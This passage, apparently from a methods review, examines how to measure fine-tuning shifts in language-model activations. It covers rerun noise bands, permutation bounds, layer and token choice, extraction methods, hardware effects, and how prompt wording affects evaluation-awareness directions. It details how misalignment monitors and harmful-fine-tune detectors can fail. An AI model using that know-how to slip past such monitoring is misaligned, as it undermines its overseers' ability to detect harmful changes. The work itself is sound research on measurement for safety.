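| Measure | Supervised, LoRA | Supervised, all weights | Preference, 29 steps | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-Jaccard distance | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
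| Weighted edge cosine | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Feature difference | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Direct activation distance | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Linear CKA | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five measures agree on supervised fine-tuning, so detecting its effect doesn't depend on how the researchers built the graph. For preference optimisation, the count ranges from zero to three out of four, depending on the measure. An analyst who tried several measures and reported only the most favourable could make this borderline result look like a discovery. Analysts should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

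Rounding can also make a difference look more certain than it is. An early draft by Chen and colleagues used weighted edge cosines saved to four decimal places. The 15 comparisons between reinforcement learning runs had only three different values, with a standard deviation of 0.000046, which is less than the rounding step of 0.0001. Dividing by this standard deviation put the supervised model 30.7 standard deviations from the runs' average. Chen and colleagues withdrew that figure and now compute such a score only if the standard deviation between reruns is larger than the rounding step.

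### How much a few reruns can prove

The original supervised model was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between its four reruns. If the distances were normally distributed, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. But four reruns give only six pairwise distances, and they aren't independent because each run contributes to three of them.

Chen and colleagues derived a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It starts from the hypothesis that the base model is just like one more rerun. The $k+1$ models are then exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any result. If the base is further from all $k$ reruns than any two reruns are from each other, the strongest possible guarantee is

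$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Call a model the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any of the others are from each other. At most one of the $k+1$ models can be the odd one out. Suppose A and B both were, and let C be any third model. Then A would have to be further from C than B is, and B would have to be further from C than A is, which is impossible. If the models are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the base is at most $1/(k+1)$.

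A larger gap between the base and the band doesn't strengthen the guarantee. With four reruns, the best possible guarantee is $p \le 0.2$, whether the base is slightly outside the band or a hundred times further away. Reaching $p \le 0.05$ takes 19 reruns, all of them further from the base than any two are from each other. The 20-run supervised band reached 1/21, or about 0.048. If the analyst considers only one base-to-run distance, the guarantee from $k$ reruns is slightly weaker, at $1/k$.

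Four reruns give six pairwise distances, but one unusual run affects three of them at once. The sample size is therefore the number of training runs, not the number of pairs, and it would be a mistake to count the distances as six draws and claim $p \le 1/7$.

An analyst can draw stronger conclusions from four runs by assuming that the noise follows a particular distribution, such as a normal one. This can be risky, as shown by the run that collapsed while another with the same recipe was unharmed.

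### The base model is not another rerun

One objection is that the base model is unlike the reruns, because they all started from it. Chen and colleagues accept this and describe exchangeability as a modelling choice.

If training only adds independent noise, the base lies at the centre of the runs and is closer to them in Euclidean distance than they are to each other. With noise in many dimensions, the base would then almost never fall outside the band by accident. But a real shift could move the centre of the runs away from the base and still leave the base inside the band.

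To see how, suppose that run $a$ has an activation shift

$$\Delta_a = \mu + e_a,$$

where $\mu$ is a common shift of length $m$, and $e_a$ is the noise peculiar to that run. The noise averages zero, is independent between runs and has a mean squared length of $s^2$. The mean squared distances are then

$$\mathrm{E}\,\|\Delta_a\|^2 = m^2 + s^2, \qquad \mathrm{E}\,\|\Delta_a - \Delta_b\|^2 = 2s^2.$$

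The first is the distance from the base to a run. The second is the distance between two runs, where the shift they share cancels but the noise from both remains. The runs are typically closer to each other than to the base only if $m$ is greater than $s$.

If $m = 3$ and $s = 4$, the typical distance from the base to a run is √(9 + 16) = 5.0, and the typical distance between runs is √(16 + 16) = 5.7. The base-to-run distance is smaller even though fine-tuning moved every run by 3 in the same direction. Without that common shift, noise alone would have put the base 4.0 from a typical run, or about 71% of the distance between runs. The analyst should therefore compare the base-to-run distance with 71% of the between-run distance.

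The inner product of two runs' shifts estimates the common part directly:

$$\mathrm{E}\,[\Delta_a \cdot \Delta_b] = m^2.$$

The terms that contain noise average to zero because the two runs' errors are independent. The mean squared base-to-run distance minus half the mean squared run-to-run distance gives the same estimate. In the example, this is 25 − 32/2 = 9, so the estimate of $m$ is 3. For the three runs with shifts (3, 4), (5, 1) and (4, 2), the pairwise inner products are 19, 20 and 22. Their average is 20.3, and its square root gives a common shift of about 4.5.

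Neuroscientists use the same method to compare patterns of brain activity. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) shows that noise inflates an ordinary squared distance, while the inner product of two independent estimates of the difference equals the true squared distance on average. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) derives the equivalent calculation from distances between and within conditions. When there is no true difference, the cross-validated estimate scatters around zero and can be negative.

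As a quick check, we can compute the cosine between two runs' shifts. It is roughly $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, so the base is typically outside the band when the cosine is above 0.5. In the example, the cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. If we read the brain-encoding figures as cosines, the base for that fine-tune would be inside the band after one layer (0.355) but well outside it at the final layer (0.860), so the test result could depend on the layer.

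Two runs are enough for an estimate of $m^2$, but not always for a precise one. If the noise has equal variance in $P$ independent dimensions, a formula from Diedrichsen and colleagues gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_a \cdot \Delta_b) = \frac{2m^2s^2 + s^4}{P}.$$

With $m = 3$, $s = 4$ and noise spread over 4,096 dimensions, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.4, so an estimate of 9 would be clearly above zero. If the shift and the same amount of noise lay in only five dimensions, the standard deviation would be 10.4, larger than the quantity being estimated. Averaging the inner products of all pairs among ten runs would reduce it to about 3.6. Real fine-tuning shifts often lie mostly along a few axes, so the noise may too, and the estimate may then be much less precise than the thousands of coordinates suggest.

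The method also assumes that the base reading has no error. Both shifts subtract the same base reading, so any error in it appears in both and inflates the estimate. One remedy is to measure one run's shift on half of the reading prompts and the other run's shift on the other half, with a separate base reading for each half.

Error in the base reading may also make the objection to exchangeability less serious for the co-activation graph. When Chen and colleagues recomputed the unchanged base on another type of processor, its graph moved about as far as a rerun would. If tiny numerical differences cause much of the variation between graphs, they affect the base too, so it may behave much like another run. This could explain why the distance from the base hardly grew with more preference training, but nobody has tested it.

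### Comparing two recipes directly

An analyst can compare runs of two fine-tuning recipes to avoid the question of whether the base model counts as a rerun. If the choice of recipe makes no difference, all the runs are exchangeable, and the base model is only a fixed point for measuring them.

After 29 steps, the four supervised runs of Chen and colleagues were 0.0571–0.0615 from the base, and the four preference runs were 0.0317–0.0356 from it. The two ranges don't overlap. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put the four largest distances in one group. If the recipes were equivalent, the chance of such a clean separation would therefore be at most 2/70, or 1/35. For $n_1$ runs of one recipe and $n_2$ of the other, the general limit is

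$$p \le \frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}.$$

Eight runs thus give $p \le 0.029$, while comparing the base with its reruns takes 19 runs to reach 0.05. Seven runs wouldn't be enough, since groups of three and four give 0.057. However, comparing two recipes shows only that one moves the model further than the other, not whether either moves it beyond that recipe's run-to-run noise.

Chen and colleagues calculated the 1/35 after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The recipes also differed in their data and dropout, and the preference runs had a learning rate ten times lower, which probably reduced their distance from the base. The separation therefore doesn't show that the preference objective causes smaller shifts. A harmful fine-tune and a matched benign control would be a cleaner comparison. With three runs of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, or 1/20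 if the researchers predicted beforehand which group would move further.

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* makes this kind of comparison with three seeds. Its bias score measures whether sentences about social groups have moved closer to positive or negative sentences since fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was +0.270 after training on harmless data and −0.112 after training on harmful data. The gap of 0.38 was about 16 times the larger of the two standard deviations across seeds, 0.024. Chance differences between runs are very unlikely to explain this gap, although with three runs of each kind, the rank argument alone can't put the probability of a chance result below 1/10.

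The gap is between the two fine-tuned models, not between the base model and the harmful one. The base model scores zero by definition, and the harmless data moved the model more than twice as far from zero as the harmful data did. Anyone who looked only at the size of the score and ignored its sign would have mistaken the harmless model for the harmful one.

Three seeds were enough to separate the extremes but not to rank the mixtures in between. Making 10% of the data harmful lowered the average score from 0.270 to −0.018, far more than the spread between seeds. With 30%, 50% and 70% harmful data, the scores were −0.033, −0.032 and +0.002. Those differences are about as large as the standard deviations between seeds at the two extremes, so they could easily be due to chance.

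The researchers also compared pairs of models trained on the same data with pairs trained on different data. In Llama, six pairs that differed only in their seeds moved 7.9 times less than six pairs with different data. Gemma failed this check because its pair trained on the same data moved more than its pair trained on different data. We therefore can't use Llama's low seed noise to estimate Gemma's, even with the same measure.

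## Layer, token position, extraction method and hardware

A rerun band applies to only one measuring procedure. Before computing it, an analyst has to choose a layer, a token position, a method for extracting the direction and a type of processor. Different choices can change both the shift and the band, even with the same models and prompts. Unlike the training noise, the analyst controls these choices, and can easily keep trying new ones until one gives a large shift.

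### Choosing a layer

Researchers often choose a layer by steering the model, or adding a direction to its activations as it writes, and checking how the text changes. Nghiem and colleagues extracted their trait directions at several candidate layers and steered the unmodified model with each one on 20 prompts. They used the greatest strength at which at least 90% of responses stayed coherent at every layer. GPT-5-mini then judged, without knowing which response was which, whether steering had strengthened or weakened the trait as intended.

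The highest-scoring layer sometimes scored only slightly higher than the second-highest. In Mistral, layer 14 scored 0.521 and layer 20 scored 0.520. In Qwen, layer 14 scored 0.589, but Nghiem and colleagues chose layer 16, which scored 0.561, because its responses were more coherent.

They later rebuilt their misalignment monitor at four layers per model to see how much the choice of layer mattered. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one. AUROC varied by only 0.013 across layers in Llama and 0.009 in Gemma, but in Mistral and Qwen the monitor did noticeably worse at some of the alternative layers.

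Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at each layer and choose the layer where it best separates prompts with and without the trait. This layer can differ from the one where steering works best. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between near and distant rewards. The probe was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and much less well from layer 23 onwards. A probe could also read an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with about 95% accuracy from layer 19 to layer 31, so high probe accuracy doesn't mean that a layer is specialised for the trait.

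Some rules choose a layer without searching for the best-performing one. Chen and colleagues used layers 14 and 22 in Qwen3-1.7B, then used a formula based on relative depth to choose layers 16 and 25 in Llama before they had any Llama results. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a rule that computes a candidate direction at two points in every layer and keeps the one most similar to the others. This picks a typical direction, which may not be the most sensitive one.

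None of these rules chooses a layer by how clearly harmful fine-tuning stands out from training noise. An analyst with spare fine-tunes could do so by dividing the average difference between harmful runs and benign controls at each layer by its standard error across seeds, and choosing the layer with the largest ratio. They would then measure the suspect model at that layer only.

### Why the largest shift is a biased choice

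Choosing the layer with the suspect model's largest shift inflates the result, because the maximum includes noise as well as signal. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a harmless fine-tune has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at each. If the layers were independent, the chance of exceeding it at one or more layers would be 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. The true figure is lower because layers aren't independent (each adds to the same running total), but it can still be well above 5%.

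If the suspect model's reported shift is its largest across several layers, the baseline should use each control's largest shift across the same layers. In this invented example, shifts for a suspect model and four benign controls are measured at three layers and given as a percentage of the base model's average activation length at that layer. Without this scaling, the largest shift would often come from a later layer because activations tend to grow with depth.

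| Model | Layer 10 | Layer 16 | Layer 22 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 12 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| Control A | 4 | 11 | 26 | 26 |
| Control B | 25 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Control C | 10 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| Control D | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

At layer 16, the suspect model moved further than every control. That comparison is fair if the analyst chose layer 16 in advance. If they chose it because the suspect's shift was largest there, they should compare that shift, 24, with the maxima in the last column, where two of the four harmless models score higher. A rerun band needs the same correction and should be built from the largest distance across layers for each pair of reruns.

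### Token position and pooling

A chat prompt ends with several formatting tokens, and measuring activations a few tokens earlier or later can change the result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared four positions between the user's message and the model's answer: the marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, the marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". Activations for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the first position but were cleanly separated by the last. The direction that represented the time horizon was also unstable across earlier positions, so a direction extracted at one token may be poorly suited to measuring activations at another.

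Sometimes the software reads the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that fixed position numbers often landed on padding, the filler that makes prompts equally long, or on the end-of-text marker. The researchers instead located the closing parenthesis of the answer option separately for each model. Analysts can catch this error by printing the selected token for a few prompts.

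The best position also depends on the text in the prompt. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built directions from prompts alone, prompts with answers, and answers alone. They steered three models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee or using many emojis, and counted an answer as a success if it was readable and showed the target behaviour. For each source, they kept the best score over the same set of layers and steering strengths.

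| Text behind the direction | Success, last token | Success, mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The last token worked better for prompts alone, and the mean worked better for prompts with answers. Ye and colleagues think the useful signal lies just before the model produces the behaviour. After an answer, the last token mostly reflects what the model has already written. They also tested prompts that stopped just before the target word, such as a sentence ending in "my" when the target was "dog". Reading the last token of these prompts gave the best results in all three models when the prompts included both an instruction and examples.

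The token position with the strongest effect can still be a bad place to measure a trait. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares directions extracted from multiple-choice prompts at two positions, just before the answer and at the end of the scenario, before the question and options. It also varies which meaning is assigned to each option. Steering with the pre-answer direction had an effect of 0.218 tied to the option's index during extraction, and only 0.017 tied to its meaning. Moving the extraction to the end of the scenario removed 98.3% of the index effect and 91.5% of the overall change in answers, and scaling the vector back up didn't restore the effect. A fine-tune that made a model favour one option index, regardless of its meaning, could therefore produce a large projection on the pre-answer direction.

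Averaging activations over tokens makes a widespread shift easier to detect, but it makes a shift concentrated in a few tokens harder to detect. Suppose fine-tuning shifts only one of 40 tokens, by 5. The average shift is then 5/40 = 0.125, which is 40 times smaller. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging reduces it by a factor of √40, or about 6.3, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.3 times lower than at the shifted token. If all 40 tokens shift equally, averaging raises the ratio by the same factor. Averaging does not reduce training noise that moves every token equally.

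Measuring activations on response tokens raises another problem, because the two models will usually write different responses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) averaged activations over generated tokens to build directions, which is reasonable because that work needed text that expressed each trait. A shift measured that way, though, would mix changes in the model with changes in the text. An analyst can avoid this by having one model write the responses, then running both models on that exact text.

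### Extraction methods can disagree

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several ways to turn activations from defining prompts into a direction:

- **A single contrast pair** gives the difference between two activations.
- **The difference of means** averages such differences over many pairs.
- **The first principal component** is the axis along which the differences vary most. Some researchers use the activations themselves.
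- **A trained probe** uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two groups.

Difference of means, linear probes and principal component analysis generally extract different directions. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' average activations, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix within each group. The difference of means gives $\delta$. A standard linear probe (linear discriminant analysis) gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which puts less weight on noisy coordinates. With groups of equal size, the first principal component of the activations is the top eigenvector of $\Sigma + \delta\delta^{\top}/4$, so it favours coordinates that vary a lot, whatever the cause.

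Suppose $\delta$ = (2, 2), and the activations within each group have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. The table shows the results of applying all three methods to the suspect shift (3, 4) and the benign control's shift (4, −3) from the earlier example.

| Method | Direction | Projection, suspect | Projection, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.9 | 0.7 |
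| First principal component | (0.12, 0.99) | 4.3 | −2.5 |
| Linear probe | (0.99, 0.11) | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The suspect model moved much further towards the trait than the control did when measured along the difference-of-means direction, but the control moved slightly further when measured along the probe direction. All three directions came from the same defining prompts.

The analyst also has to decide whether to centre the pair differences before computing the principal component, and which sign to give it. Ye and colleagues centred the differences by subtracting their mean, so their component describes how the pairs vary around that mean, which is the direction the difference of means would return. The sign is arbitrary because an axis and its opposite explain the same variance. The analyst can set it by, for example, requiring a higher average projection for the prompts with the trait.

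Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that two extraction methods gave very different directions in real models. For five traits in a Llama and a Qwen model, they computed the difference of means and the first principal component from the same 50 pairs of prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. An arbitrary sign could explain the negative values, but no cosine exceeded 0.54 in absolute value. Steering with either direction still gave similar scores on classifiers for the traits, differing by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

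Directions can differ almost as much when the extraction method stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the difference of means to build three "evil" directions for the base model OLMo-3-7B. One came from descriptions of an evil character, another from dialogues and the third from stories. The cosine between any two was below 0.5, both in OLMo and in a second model, Apertus-8B. All three directions made OLMo's text more evil, by averages of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points on a 100-point scale, but the kinds of evil differed. Sadism, for example, became very rare with the dialogue direction.

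Changing the model that selected the usable responses had much less effect than changing the format of the text. The cosine similarity between directions built with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and those built with DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.994 for descriptions, 0.928 for dialogues and 0.983 for stories.

Part of the disagreement between formats may still be sampling noise, since 72% of the description pairs passed the selection filter but only 14% of the dialogue pairs did. To check, an analyst can build each direction twice from separate halves of its defining prompts. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the cosines between the two halves for each method. If the errors are independent, noise alone would reduce the cosine between two half-sample directions, one from each method, from 1 to about

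$$\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

With $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_2 = 0.8$, this ceiling is 0.85. A measured cosine of 0.5 would then suggest a real difference between the methods.

### Why equal steering does not mean equal measurement

The disagreement may be harmless because different directions can work equally well. Braun (2025) supports this for steering in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which compared seven prompt types on 36 behaviour datasets and found that they gave distinct directions with similar overall performance. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise call the limitation "representational, not functional".

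Their mathematical argument also explains why the reply fails for measurement. For small changes, a matrix $J$ describes how the model's output responds to a change in its activations. If the later layers ignore a vector $v_0$, then $Jv_0 = 0$, and adding it to a steering vector $v$ has no effect on the output:

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv.$$

But it does change the measured projection of a shift:

$$\Delta \cdot (v + v_0) = \Delta \cdot v + \Delta \cdot v_0.$$

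Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) to the activations then has the same effect as adding (1, 2). But if we scale both vectors to length 1, the projections of the shift (3, 4) onto them are 3 and 4.9. We can't use steering tests to determine which number better represents the change in the trait.

The possible disagreement depends on the cosine $c$ between two unit directions. If a shift has projection $s$ on the first direction, its projection on the second is

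$$s' = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;t,$$

where $t$ is its projection on the part of the second direction that is perpendicular to the first. With $c = 0.5$ and $s = 2$, the second projection would be 2.7 if $t$ were 2, but −0.7 if $t$ were −2. Two directions can both steer successfully and still disagree about whether fine-tuning moved a model towards the trait.

The evidence that the directions are interchangeable is also weaker than the classifier scores suggest. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector to each steering vector, the trait classifier scores barely changed. But the addition changed the models' next-token scores by 85–105% as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and by 54–84% as much in Llama.

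### Where the extraction held up

A measure that combines several directions can be more stable than the individual directions. Nghiem and colleagues wrote five prompts for each side of seven traits, then rebuilt the trait directions and the dominant axis of change across the traits 20 times, using three randomly chosen prompts per side each time. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts. The table compares the results with the original directions and dominant axis.

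| Measure | Original prompts | Random subsets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of single directions with the originals | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Lowest such cosine | 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Cosine of the dominant axis with the original | 1 | 0.97 on average, 0.91 at worst | 0.958 |
| Dangerous checkpoints missed | 1.8% | 2.8% on average, 7.4% at worst | 8.8% |

The dominant axis always kept a cosine of at least 0.91, even when a single direction fell to 0.65. These figures aren't directly comparable because the axis is a list of seven trait weights, while each direction has thousands of coordinates. Random vectors typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.38 in seven dimensions, but only about 0.016 in 4,096. The axis can also keep the same weights while the directions themselves change.

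The paraphrased monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.984 compared with 0.989 originally, but at the old threshold it missed almost five times as many dangerous checkpoints. Choosing a new threshold reduced the miss rate to 4.6%, compared with 2.3% for the original prompts when their threshold was also rechosen. An analyst who changes the extraction therefore needs to recompute the threshold, even if the new directions look much like the old ones.

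### Hardware

Chen and colleagues discovered the hardware effect when they couldn't reproduce their own graph of the base model, even though the code, software libraries, texts and model weights were the same. The old and new graphs were 0.0367 apart, which means about 187 of the 10,000 connections had changed. Two reruns of their supervised fine-tune differ by about as much.

According to job records, the graphs that failed to reproduce came from L40S or A100 graphics processors, while those from the H100 and H200, which share the Hopper architecture, reproduced exactly. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt four of the old graphs on their original types of processor and got exact copies. When rebuilt on an H200, the same four differed from the originals by 0.030 to 0.037, probably because the processors round differently, which changes which connections make the top 10,000.

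Chen and colleagues first read the base model on one type of processor and most of the fine-tuned models on others, so differences in hardware could have been mistaken for effects of training. The counts for preference optimisation seemed to rise with training, but that pattern disappeared when they rebuilt every graph on an H200, and they withdrew their claim of a dose effect. After 60 training steps, for example, the run closest to the base model was originally 0.0340 away, just above the band's upper edge of 0.0329. On the H200 it was 0.0317 away, just inside the band.

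The large supervised effect remained, although the original checkpoint's score fell from 20.0 to 17.8 standard deviations. Hardware differences probably matter less for an average activation, because there is no cutoff that a tiny change could push it across. An analyst can check this by measuring the unmodified model's activations on both types of processor and comparing the difference with the shift attributed to fine-tuning.

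### What to fix and what to vary

The analyst should choose one main procedure before measuring the suspect model, then try a few alternatives to see how far the conclusion depends on the procedure.

| Choice | Fix in advance | Vary as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One layer, chosen by depth, on the base model or on separate fine-tunes | A few other layers, including one early and one late |
| Token position | The exact token, named by its place in the chat format | The mean over the same text, and a neighbouring formatting token |
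| Extraction method | The formula, any centring and the sign | A second method, and separate halves of the defining prompts |
| Hardware | One type of processor and one set of software versions for all models | The base model on a second type of processor |

Each combination of layer, token position and extraction method needs its own rerun band and controls, because these choices affect the noise as well as the shift. Three layers, two positions and two extraction methods make twelve procedures. If the analyst reports the largest of the twelve results, the baseline must also use the largest of the same twelve for each rerun or control.

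Averaging the twelve results and treating their spread as random error would also be a mistake, since the layers and methods aren't a random sample and each measures something slightly different. If a shift is outside its band at layer 16 but inside it at layer 20, the analyst should report both results and say which layer they chose beforehand.

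## The prompts that define a direction

After fixing the layer, token position and extraction formula, a researcher still has to write the prompts that define the direction. Two researchers can write different prompts for the same trait and get different directions, but readers can't tell from the reported score how much it depends on the wording.

A direction contains whatever differs between the two sets of prompts that define it. Suppose each prompt consists of a framing, such as "this is a test", followed by a task. If both sets use the same tasks, subtracting one set's average activation from the other's largely removes the effect of the tasks and leaves the difference between the framings. That difference includes the trait, but also any difference in length, tone, topic or vocabulary.

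Two studies each treat a vector as a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but they derive it from very different prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that tell the model it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example pair in which both prompts ask the model if it knows it is being evaluated, and only the answer, yes or no, differs.

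### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) changed only the wording. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing, giving 36 pairs with identical task text. The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

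Each model's score measured how well the direction separated 400 test items, some of them multiple-choice questions about testing and the others real user requests. With the AUROC computed separately at each layer $\ell$, the score was

$$\max_\ell \,|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5|,$$

so 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation. This table shows three wordings with the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching a trial. Only the framing for ordinary use differs.

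| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first wording would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, while one using the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 wordings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15.

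Published studies disagree in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness rises with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports irregular or inverse trends within model families. Both correlations lie inside Noël's range, so wording could explain the disagreement. But the two studies also tested different models, so wording may not be the cause.

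With only four models, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance. To check this, Noël split the test items into halves 20 times and recomputed each wording's slope on both halves. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of items, so the choice of items doesn't explain most of the variation. But this doesn't show that the slopes reflect a real trend with size, because they would also be repeatable if size had no effect and each model responded to each wording in its own way.

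In two other model families, the correlation was also positive for some wordings and negative for others. Across six sizes of Qwen3, it ranged from −0.62 to nearly +1 and was positive for 67% of wordings. Across four sizes of OLMo-2, it ranged from −0.84 to nearly +1 and was positive for 83%.

### How far apart the directions are

For one wording, directions built from separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68°. Reading the last token instead of averaging over tokens gave similar cosines, 0.98 and 0.35 respectively.

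The cosine of 0.9995 between halves is so high because the task text cancels out. Even a single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the full one. In Manek's prompts, where the items themselves vary, a single item's direction had a cosine of only 0.138 to the full one, and separate halves had a cosine of 0.931 to each other. Close agreement between halves therefore shows that the analyst has enough items for the wording used, but it is not evidence about other wordings.

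Each of the 36 directions is one evaluation average minus one ordinary-use average, so all of them come from just 12 sets of activations. Noël attributed 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part that all wordings share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. If the framings contribute independently, these shares imply the following cosines:

| What two wordings share | Implied cosine |
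|---|---|
| The evaluation framing | 0.67 |
| The ordinary-use framing | 0.59 |
| Neither framing | 0.27 |

These average to the observed 0.37 over all pairs of wordings. Two researchers who independently write both framings should therefore expect a cosine closer to 0.27.

Directions for other traits also depend on the prompts, some more than others. Braun found cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between directions built from the same datasets with different prompt types. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts across several prompt formats. When the format changed, ten shared axes accounted for 71–75% of the movement in the directions. The study attributes this movement to register, the style of the text. Directions for content and emotion were stable, but 25 concept pairs were among the 5% most sensitive to format in all three models tested. An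 analyst can't assume that a result about prompt wording for one trait applies to another.

### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory estimates how much of a measurement's variation comes from each choice the researcher made. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s, and researchers have long used it to study the reliability of tests. The object of measurement is what the researcher wants to compare, and the facets are the conditions that could reasonably have been different. In Noël's study, the object is the model and the facets are the wording and the items.

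The researcher must first decide which conditions count as equivalent. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on the theory, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than another wording. The same distinction applies to prompts that define a direction. A prompt about harmless role-play and one about fraud don't define the same trait, even if both mention deception.

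The theory then splits each score into parts. For model $m$, wording $w$ and item block $i$,

$$X_{mwi} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_w + \nu_i + \nu_{mw} + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{wi} + e_{mwi}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The main effects $\nu_m$, $\nu_w$ and $\nu_i$ measure how far a model, wording or item block lies above or below that average. The interaction $\nu_{mw}$ is the part of a model's response to a wording that the two main effects don't predict. The other interactions are defined the same way, and $e_{mwi}$ is the remainder. The variance of each part is called its variance component.

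The first table shows both a main effect and an interaction. Switching from the agent wording to the private-chat wording raises the average of the smallest and largest models' scores by 0.02, which is the main effect of wording. But the smallest model's score rises by 0.07 while the largest model's falls by 0.03. This difference is the interaction, and it reverses the models' order. Averaged over the two wordings, the models score almost the same, 0.206 and 0.203.

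The reliability coefficient is the share of variance that reflects real differences between models when the aim is to rank them. For $k$ wordings and $n$ item blocks,

$$\mathrm{E}\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{\text{err}}^2}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{err}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{kn}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{err}}^2$ is the variance of the errors that can change the ranking. A coefficient of 1 means that another set of wordings and items would rank the models identically, and 0 means that the ranking is all noise. The variance excludes the main effects of wording and items because they move every model's score equally. Those effects do matter when comparing scores with a fixed cutoff, so researchers use a stricter coefficient, $\Phi$, for that purpose.

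Repeating a measurement under identical conditions can make it look more reliable than it is. In Kishore's simulated example, language models rated 120 short texts. Repeated ratings with the same prompt and model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 when other prompts and models were treated as equally valid. Running the same prompt and model five times raised this to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

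### Why more items do not help

The choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in Noël's scores. The models' average scores across wordings differed very little compared with how much the scores moved when the wording or items changed, though the models may still have differed considerably inside. The smallest model scored highest under 11 of the 36 wordings, and the largest did under 14.

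With one wording and one item block, the reliability was 0.018. To see why, set the variance between models to 1. Noël's results then imply a variance of about 46 for the interaction between wording and model, 3.4 for the interaction between items and model, and 5 for the remainder. The reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5} \approx 0.018.$$

Unlimited items would remove the 3.4 and the 5 but leave the 46, because every item would still use the same direction. The reliability would rise only to 1/47, or 0.021. With unlimited wordings and Noël's four item blocks, it would rise to 0.54.

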